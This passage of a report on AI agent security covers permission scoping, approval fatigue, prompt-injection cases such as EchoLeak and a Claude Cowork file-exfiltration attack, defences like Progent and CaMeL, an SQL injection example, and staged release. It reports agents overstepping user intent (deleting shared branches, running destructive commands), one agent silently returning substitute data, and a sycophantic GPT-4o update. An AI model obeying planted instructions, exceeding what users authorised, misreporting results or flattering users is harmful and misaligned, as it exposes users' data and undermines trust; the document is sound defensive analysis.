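The figures describe published code, so a server that nobody installed counts as much as one with thousands of users. They also measure how long credentials last and how servers receive them, but not how much access they grant, which is also part of least privilege. An OAuth token may open a whole mailbox, for example, while a static key may open only one folder. If all three percentages are shares of the full set, about a quarter of the servers need credentials but fall into neither of the two groups. As with IBM's survey of breached organisations, a high rate of bad practice does not show how many incidents it causes.

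OAuth is an old alternative to long-lived keys, but developers can use it only if the outside service supports it. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, notes that MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025, but that many of the services people want to connect do not support it. For those, the user has to hand over a long-lived key.

### Where access limits run out

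Least privilege helps little when the task itself needs dangerous access. An agent that manages a company's servers, for example, must be able to shut them down. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but it now grants that access routinely because its developers get more done. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes also have to be configured for each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks their isolation.

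Permissions also cannot encode what the user meant. The same post describes cases from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. A developer's account rightly has permission to delete branches and cancel jobs, so a credential check would not block either action.

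Scoped permissions would probably not have prevented all 23 wrong-target cases among Wang and colleagues' real-harm incidents, because they stop such an error only if the wrong target lies outside the agent's scope. An agent can usually be denied access to a live database during development, but often not to the wrong one of two customer folders.

A permission can also be broader than its owner thought. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic had thought of the list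 as a set of destinations, but approving an address also allowed every function available there. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

### People who approve almost everything

Confirmation steps are supposed to cover these gaps, since users know what they meant. Early in 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August, reports a figure of 97%.

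An attentive reviewer would approve most requests, because most are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence of how they review. They evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic tested attention directly by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous would have run.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session about 17% did, but after 50 or more requests the share fell to about 5%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic approval classifier, which blocked 937 of them. The published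 counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier before a command ran would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Human approval adds almost nothing here because people mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught.

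Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it used to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, and a developer working on a company's live systems may read more carefully. The pattern was similar in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

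Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules cover a language interpreter such as Python, which can run nearly anything. If nobody catches any dangerous commands in a quarter of sessions, and people catch 13.6% of them in the rest, requiring approval for each action stops roughly 10% of them. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from two different groups of people, but it is far below the 100% that a reviewer assumes when writing "a confirmation step would have prevented this".

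One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, psychological acceptability, is that protection must be easy enough to use that people apply it correctly out of habit. Per-action approval is hard to reconcile with this principle because a developer must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own internal use. Inside the sandbox, the agent can change files in its working folder and connect to approved servers without asking, but it needs permission to go further. The file and network limits are both necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out any secrets it can read, and one with open file access could tamper with the sandbox. The 84% figure measures the drop in requests, not in accidents. Sandboxing improves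 safety to the extent that it blocks actions a tired person would have approved, or that people read the remaining requests more carefully.

The other option is the classifier, which also has trouble judging intent. Anthropic found that it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes production changes themselves.

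### Whether agents need new permission systems

The objection that nobody knows in advance what access a task needs is strongest for general assistants. They get a different request every few minutes, and what a task involves often becomes clear only halfway through.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows. The new part is that a language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more.

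In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the rule-writing model proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a further revision limits posts to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to follow it, but the call fails because no rule allows sending email.

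An attacker could also try to fool the model that writes the rules, so Progent checks each revision with a solver, a conventional program that uses logic to determine whether the new rules allow any call the old ones did not. A revision that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any needs approval. In the tests, 6% of revisions needed approval.

Shi and colleagues measured how often planted instructions succeeded on two public sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and ASB.

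| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o as the agent | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o as the agent | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B as the agent | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. In the two main tests, with GPT-4o, the simulated user approved every request for more permissions, so the result does not depend on anyone paying attention, which is a strength given how people respond to permission requests. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The table also shows a much smaller absolute benefit for a model that already resists planted instructions, about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 against 39 for GPT-4o.

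*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* criticises Progent on three grounds. Progent checks only tool calls, so it misses attacks that only make the agent give the user false information. Its guarantees are only as good as its rules, and malicious text in a tool's output might lead it to loosen those rules. The solver partly addresses this last problem because it detects any loosening, but somebody still has to refuse the change. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that careless approvals and vague requests weaken the protection, and that the system does not cover agents that work by clicking on a screen.

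A larger gap is that both sets of tests cover attacks, while most of the real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue happened without an attacker. Progent might well stop an agent from touching a database not mentioned in the task. But if a user asks the agent to delete "old branches", the model that writes the rules has to infer which branches the user means, just as the agent does.

Ganesan proposes a more ambitious system, in which secure hardware holds a separate key for each service and a person signs a statement of what the agent may do with each key. He thinks it would have blocked three of his five cases and contained the other two, but these are his own judgements, and he has not yet fully built the system. It also relies on human approval for high-risk actions such as publishing software. Much of it combines existing parts in a new way, including OAuth and passkeys, the hardware-held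 keys that people use instead of passwords.

New components also add risk. Across its products, Anthropic found that the standard isolation software held up and that the failures were in the components its engineers had written around it, including the filter that let files out of Claude Cowork. A permission system built for agents has not been through the years of attacks that hardened the older software.

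Progent is best described as an old principle that new tooling applies to each task. As Shi and colleagues note, cloud providers have long offered languages for writing access rules. Blocking whatever no rule allows is another of the 1975 principles. On ASB, handwritten rules cut the attack success rate to zero, compared with 3.9% for rules generated by a model. The people who wrote the rules could study a fixed set of tasks first, as could a company whose agent does one job. A general assistant has no such fixed set. Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, in which a model picks the permitted tools at the start and ignores their arguments, but it let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work.

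## Input handling, prompt injection and untrusted components

Input handling is meant to keep harmful material from misleading an agent, and permissions limit the damage if that fails. Most of the usual input-handling methods still work when a program contains a language model, but separating data from commands does not.

### How ordinary software handles input

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by typing in an email address. The shop's program can reject anything without an @ sign. It can also limit the length, because no real address has a million characters and a very long one could exhaust the server's memory. These checks take little effort and catch accidents as well as attacks, but they can miss harmful text that is short and looks normal.

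Separating data from commands gives stronger protection. Many databases take their commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer builds the command by pasting the customer's text between two quotation marks. This works for ordinary addresses, but a visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` turns the command into this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

In this attack, called SQL injection, the visitor's first quotation mark ends the address early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', every order meets the condition, and the visitor gets everybody's orders.

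A parameterised query prevents it. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the address belongs:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command from this text alone. It receives the customer's text separately and uses it only as a value to compare, so it looks for a customer whose address is literally `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds nobody. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type. Banning quotation marks would be a much worse solution, since it would also reject a customer named O'Brien.

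### Why the separation fails in a language model

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection, as many security professionals do. He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it. The recruiter thinks of the CV as data, but the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, with no equivalent of the question mark in the parameterised query, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it.

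David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that has more privileges than an attacker and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". His advice is to make attacks harder, limit what a successful one can do, and consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

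The history of SQL injection also gives some cause for concern. David C dates its peak to around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL but few had protected themselves. Better defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches. Prompt injection has no complete fix, and even a complete fix would only help the organisations that used it.

His argument is about what happens inside the model. It leaves open whether engineers can build the missing separation around it.

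### The boundary missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the files and emails they have access to. Since anybody can email an employee, a stranger's text could enter the same prompt as confidential documents. No boundary stopped that text from influencing what Copilot did with the documents. Aim Labs, which discovered the EchoLeak vulnerability, called this an "LLM scope violation".

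Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the incident in *EchoLeak*. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft was already using a detector for injected instructions, removing outside links from Copilot's answers, and limiting the addresses from which the Copilot window could load content, but the Aim Labs researchers got past all three defences.

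The detector is new tooling, while the limits on links and addresses are routine controls on output, so EchoLeak does not clearly support either side. The routine controls failed for familiar reasons. One filter missed some forms of what it was supposed to remove, and one approved address allowed more than its owner intended, much like the approved address in Claude Cowork.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes include stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. These options restore the missing boundary, but Copilot may then ignore emails the user needs. Neither change requires the model to get better at recognising instructions.

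Nobody has documented harm to a customer from EchoLeak. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected, and the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none". The same entry places the flaw in a general category for injection, defined as a failure to neutralise "special elements". That definition fits SQL injection, where the quotation mark is such an element, but it fits EchoLeak poorly because ordinary sentences can carry a malicious instruction.

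Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that a dozen products had already suffered attacks like EchoLeak. He attributes them to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and the ability to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. An office assistant has to read both private files and incoming mail to be useful, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

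### Detectors and marked text

Microsoft (2025) describes several layers of defence against prompt injection, including a detector (Prompt Shields), a method of marking untrusted text (Spotlighting), requests for the user's consent, and fixed rules that block known routes for leaking data. The consent requests and fixed rules are routine controls, while the detector and marking method were developed for language models.

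A detector is usually a small model trained on examples of planted instructions and of harmless text. It scores each email, web page or tool result before the agent reads it, and the system blocks or removes anything that scores above a threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also removes more legitimate text. If one email in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it finds. A company that blocks every flagged email will lose a lot of ordinary mail. If it asks employees to check the flagged emails instead, they will soon start approving everything.

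*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against the fixed attacks that researchers commonly use and against attacks adapted to each defence. The table shows the results for three text filters on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. DataFilter tries to remove the malicious part of a text and keep the rest.

| Filter | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
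|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

With no defence, 52.4% of the adapted attacks succeeded, so all three filters still helped. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is harder to attack, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. But PIGuard's perfect score against fixed attacks poorly predicted its performance against an attacker who kept trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive testing defeated many published defences against prompt injection.

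With the PIGuard and ProtectAI filters, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model, because the filters removed harmless content that the agents needed.

Marking labels the text but leaves it in place. A developer might put an outside email between tags, or change its formatting, and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. This takes little effort, and David C accepts that it makes attacks harder. But the model processes the tags as more text, so they only change how likely it is to follow the attacker's instructions. Ma and colleagues found Spotlighting, a form of marking, to be one of the less effective defences.

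The risk of prompt injection also depends on how much the user leaves to outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups. In the first, the user gives every detail, such as the new address when asking the agent to change an address. In the second, the user names the action but leaves the details to a file, as in "pay the bill in this document". In the third, the text also determines the action, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases in the first group and 54.2% in the third.

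A better detector would probably narrow this gap but not close it. If a user asks an agent to follow a to-do list, the list is supposed to contain instructions. An item that an attacker added may look just like the others, and the text alone may not show who wrote it.

### One email task in CaMeL

Information-flow tracking doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. Its best-known form is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as splitting the work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside text, and the quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A conventional program called an interpreter carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

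Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Julie a summary of Monday's meeting notes, but an outsider has added a line to the notes with instructions to send a copy to another address.

1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program: find the notes, get a summary, look up Julie's address, and send her the summary.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and records where they came from and who may read them. The planning model does not see the notes.
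3. The quarantined model writes the summary. The planted line might distort it, but this model has no way of sending an email. The interpreter attaches the same record to the summary as to the notes.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks it against a security policy, for example that private data may go only to people entitled to read it. If Julie is entitled to read the notes, the interpreter sends her the summary. If she is not, it blocks the email.

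The outsider cannot add a second email because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the notes. A parameterised query works similarly, because the database fixes the command's structure before the customer's text arrives.

The policy check covers cases where outside text supplies one of the details. If the user had asked to send the summary to everyone listed in the notes, the outsider could have added a name. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what the interpreter can block.

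Some attacks remain possible. The summary that reaches Julie may be false. If the program contains a choice, such as marking the email urgent when the notes mention a deadline, an outsider can influence that choice by mentioning a deadline. Peters-Gill and colleagues also report other researchers' criticism that the interpreter sometimes misses indirect influence, where outside text determines which value the program uses without supplying the value itself.

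The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gave tasks to specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL. When the coordinator included text from a database in its request to a second agent, that agent treated the whole request as trusted, so an instruction planted in the database took effect. They fixed this by splitting each request into two fields, one for the coordinator's instruction and one for outside data. The interpreter keeps outside data out of the instruction field.

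### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) report the most recent measurements in *CapLite*. They tested several defences, along with their own system, CapLite, on 15 openly available models, using the AgentDojo tasks and fixed attacks. The table includes Progent, the permission system in which a model writes the rules for each task. The last column measures computation by the number of tokens the models read and wrote.

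| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and 17 of those were on a single model. But agents protected by CaMeL completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as unprotected agents. The planning model often could not write a working program. This happened in more than 15% of runs on eight of the 15 models, and in 68% of runs on one model.

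These figures probably overstate how many completed tasks a company would lose if it used a leading model. Thirteen of the 15 models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and small models struggle to write a correct program in advance. Xu and colleagues also had a rival system to promote. Peters-Gill and colleagues included stronger models and found a smaller loss. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One of their team, Ilia Shumailov, helped to create CaMeL, so they had some reason to present it favourably. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models.

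Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent could not change its plan after seeing the data. An ordinary agent can try another tool when it finds an unexpected problem, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths that the planning model planned in advance. In several cases an agent could not get data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones instead, and the program continued as if it had received the requested data.

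Planning ahead takes an especially large amount of computation for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover many possible situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a test in which CaMeL increased the models' output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000.

Better models could arguably make all of this unnecessary. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent tests without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5. Protecting each agent with CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the benefit went to the weaker models, and GPT-5.5 gained no measurable security.

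Attackers can use attacks that were not in the test, which weakens that argument. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as immunity, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model included. Larger models are not necessarily safer either. Xu and colleagues found that within two families of open models, the larger ones followed planted instructions more often.

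CaMeL's main advantage over a well-trained model is that its protection does not depend on predicting what attackers will write. That may justify completing noticeably fewer tasks when an agent makes payments. The loss is harder to justify when an agent drafts replies for a person to check, particularly since prompt injection has caused few of the documented harmful incidents.

### Installed components are inputs too

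Agents also load software, including tool servers, ordinary code packages, and skills (folders of written instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task). A malicious component can do more damage than a malicious email because its code may run with the agent's permissions, and the model usually treats the component's description as trustworthy.

CaMeL does not protect against this because its planning model relies on the tool descriptions. Xu and colleagues likewise assume for CapLite that the tools and their documentation can be trusted. Anyone who uses information-flow tracking therefore still has to check components in the ordinary way.

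Software teams have three established methods for controlling changes to components. *Pinning* means recording the exact version of a component and refusing to install any other, so that an update cannot arrive unnoticed. *Signing* lets a publisher attach a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce, which shows who released the component and that nobody has altered it since. With *approval by content hash*, the system stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file the user approved, and asks for approval again if the file's hash no longer matches. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash.

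Agents need this last check because, as Microsoft (2025) warned, a tool can change after a user has approved it and start leaking data. In August 2025, the security company Check Point demonstrated such a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor linked a user's approval to the name of a tool server in a settings file. Anyone who could edit that file could later change the command listed under the approved name, and Cursor would run it without asking again. Cursor's developers fixed the flaw by requiring a new approval after any change. This required no AI-specific invention, since programmers have used hashes to detect altered files for decades.

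A hash cannot show whether the first version was safe. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported more than 300 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public directory for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Most belonged to a single campaign that told users to install password-stealing software disguised as a prerequisite. These skills were malicious from the start, so pinning them or approving their hashes would have preserved the malicious version. A signature would have helped only users who accepted skills from publishers they already had reason to trust. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenClaw as its main case study of real-world security failures.

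Microsoft's advice to allow only approved packages and applications would have been more useful here, if somebody had examined each skill before approving it. But this policy makes employees wait for new tools, and some will install them without approval.

Hash approval also can't detect every change to a tool server that runs on someone else's computer. The user can check the hash of the server's description, but the operator can change the program behind it at any time. Each update also triggers another approval request, so frequent updates add to approval fatigue.

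### How far routine practice goes

Routine practices cover installed components fairly well and can also limit the damage from a successful injection. Developers can treat all model output as untrusted input by sending values to a database through parameterised queries and refusing to load images from unknown addresses. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early ones may leave traces.

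He also recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have no access to the company's files until it had finished. Nobody has to decide whether the email contains an instruction, but the rule also prevents many things people want from an assistant, such as answering a customer's question by looking up the order.

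CapLite goes further by requiring a model to list every action that will change something before the agent reads any outside text. Ordinary code then allows each action only if the recipient, amount or other important detail appears word for word in the user's request. This is close to the old practice of checking input against a list of permitted values, and it explains why no attack succeeded. However, an agent asked to pay the bill in a document cannot use the amount in the document without asking the user to confirm it. Nobody answered these confirmation requests in the tests, and they accounted for 8–12% of CapLite's failures. A real user would answer them, and might well approve a false amount.

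Routine practice cannot determine whether a piece of text is an instruction that the agent should follow. For many tasks this doesn't matter, because the user has already said what to do. It matters most when a user tells an agent to act on whatever an email or a to-do list contains. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent and DRIFT, which both restrict an agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11% even on these tasks. They often did so by allowing the agent only to read, which is safe but prevents it from doing the requested work.

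## Testing, staged release and rollback

Permissions and input handling limit what a running system can do, while testing and staged release are meant to act earlier, by keeping a faulty change away from most users. There is a strong precedent in ordinary software. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) randomly sampled 198 failures from the severe problems users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines.

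In 48 of the 198 failures, all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. In 92% of these catastrophic failures, the program detected a non-fatal error, such as a failed network call, and then handled it incorrectly. Bad error handling contributed to only 25% of the less severe failures.

Simple tests or code reviews would have caught the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the mistake was visible without any knowledge of the system. For example, the error-handling code only wrote a line in a log, or it contained nothing but a "TODO" note. Code left unfinished in this second way brought down a production cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed the problem.

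Yuan and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on judging, after a failure, whether a test would have caught it. They wrote a program that searches code for the simplest of these mistakes and ran it on nine systems. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it found.

The 58% is imprecise because it represents only about 28 of 48 catastrophic failures. The true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 44% to 71%, and 21 of the 48 failures came from a single system. The sample also comes from bug trackers, where users seldom report configuration mistakes. The projects were mature, and their developers already used automated bug finders and tested with deliberately injected errors. If they still left error-handling code untested, ordinary teams probably do too, so testing could prevent more failures than it does now.

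### What carries over to AI

The finding by Yuan and colleagues applies directly to the conventional code around a model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Microsoft in which somebody deployed an invalid model, the code ignored the resulting error, and the model kept serving requests.

It applies less well to decisions the model makes. Replit's agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, which is also a bad response to an unexpected result. But no line of code contained that response, so testers could not have found it by running every line.

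Faults in AI systems can also be hard to reproduce. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures they studied were certain to recur given the same events in the same order, but a model may respond differently each time. If it makes a destructive choice in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The tester also has to recognise a failure. A crash is obvious, but a confident wrong answer may look like a right one.

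### Operators' own records

In *How ML Breaks*, which predates the current generation of language models, Papasian and Underwood (2020) classified outages of one of Google's largest and oldest continuous machine learning (ML) pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. They concluded that most outages had more to do with spreading the work across many machines than with ML.

Two summaries of their talk give slightly different numbers. Huyen (2022), in *Data distribution shifts and monitoring*, reports that 60 of 96 failures (62.5%) had causes not directly related to ML, such as a scheduler's mistake or data joined incorrectly, which leaves up to 37.5% for ML. McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems at 40%. Both summaries support the conclusion that most of the failures were ordinary faults.

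McGlohon, at Google, lists badly validated releases among the usual causes of incidents. The organisations in these cases had a release process, but the fault got through it. Counting such a case as "preventable by testing" is fair only if somebody would realistically have written the improved test.

Outage records also over-represent faults that somebody noticed. Huyen notes that a slow or broken translation service is easy to detect, but users may rely on a wrong translation because they cannot tell it is wrong. She expects ML-specific failures to be a small share of the total but harder to find and fix. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, writes that the public is often first to detect an incident because model quality is hard to monitor.

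Chen and colleagues studied incidents at Microsoft's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. To study causes and fixes, they used only high-severity incidents that had a detailed analysis.

| Root cause | Share of high-severity incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code bug | 21.5% |
| Customer's incorrect use | 14.1% |
| Operator's error | 12.7% |

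Elsewhere they give code bugs as 22.5%, but only 21.5% makes the column add up to 100%.

| What ended the incident | Share of high-severity incidents |
|---|---|
| Improvised fix | 22.4% |
| Recovery without intervention | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% |
| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% |
| Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Code fix | 7.6% |

Engineers ended twice as many incidents by rolling back to an earlier version as by fixing code. This is normal under time pressure, because engineers can roll back before anyone understands the fault.

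An engineer in 2005 would have recognized nearly all of the listed causes, which supports the case for routine controls. However, many of these incidents were slow or unavailable services, which are very different from the harms that make up most of the AI Incident Database. Degraded performance was the main symptom in 49.8% of incidents.

The symptoms were less familiar than the causes. In 14.5% of the incidents, the service returned an answer without reporting an error, but the answer was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Faulty graphics processors, for instance, could make a model produce gibberish. A monitor that only counts failed requests and measures response times would record these responses as normal if they arrived promptly.

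People rather than monitors caught 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The generative AI monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many monitors were adapted from older ones. The gap may well have narrowed since early 2024. Microsoft withheld the raw counts, so outsiders cannot calculate the percentages' uncertainty.

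### How a staged release works

Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind its customer-service assistant.

1. Engineers run the new version on stored questions and compare its scores with the old version's. This is offline evaluation, and no customer sees the answers.
2. They send perhaps 1% of real conversations to the new version and compare the two groups. Engineers call this a canary release.
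3. If the measurements stay within limits set beforehand, they raise the share to 10%, then 50%, then everybody, with a pause at each stage.
4. They keep measuring after the release, because customers and their questions change.
5. If a measurement crosses its limit, they send traffic back to the old version, which they have kept ready.

Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, describes a similar gate inside a company. Teams may experiment freely, but a model has to meet set conditions before its owners can promote it to production. His warning signs include incomplete data, stalled training, slow responses and a significant change in model quality. A computer can detect all but the last by counting or timing something. Underwood calls the question of who should handle quality problems "unsolved".

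McGlohon recommends validating configuration and data as well as code, since a change to any of them can alter what a model does. The same reasoning applies to prompts. A one-line edit to a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) can change every answer, yet may look too small to need testing.

The trial has to be large enough to show a difference. If harmful answers rise from 1% of conversations to 2%, the company needs about 2,300 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If they rise only to 1.1%, it needs about 163,000 per group. A popular chatbot reaches that number quickly, but a small firm's chatbot may never reach it. Any company running such a trial also needs a way to decide which answers were harmful.

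The results of each stage must also arrive before the next one begins. Huyen gives the example of fraud detection, where customers typically have one to three months to dispute a payment. A bank that tests a new fraud model on 1% of payments for a week will learn whether the model is slow or crashes, but very little about how much fraud it misses.

Rollback has limits. Huyen describes a company whose model for forecasting grocery demand worked well at first but was unusable a year later. No release had caused the decline, so returning to an earlier version would not have helped. Rolling back an agent also does not undo actions it has already taken, and restoring lost data requires a separate backup.

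### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its fullest account a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

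OpenAI followed nearly every step of a staged release. It ran offline evaluations and safety tests, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small group of users in a trial. The offline scores looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch.

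People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures whether users like the answers will favour a flattering model. Adding more users to the trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

Rollback did work. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began rolling back to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Without an earlier version, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model while people kept using it.

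OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, run an early test phase with volunteers, and block launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good. The sycophancy evaluations are new tooling, but letting a tester's concerns stop a launch is an old practice that might have been enough to prevent this incident.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

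Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains why some of its Claude models gave worse answers for several weeks that summer. Three faults overlapped:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration sometimes put stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones, into answers to English questions.
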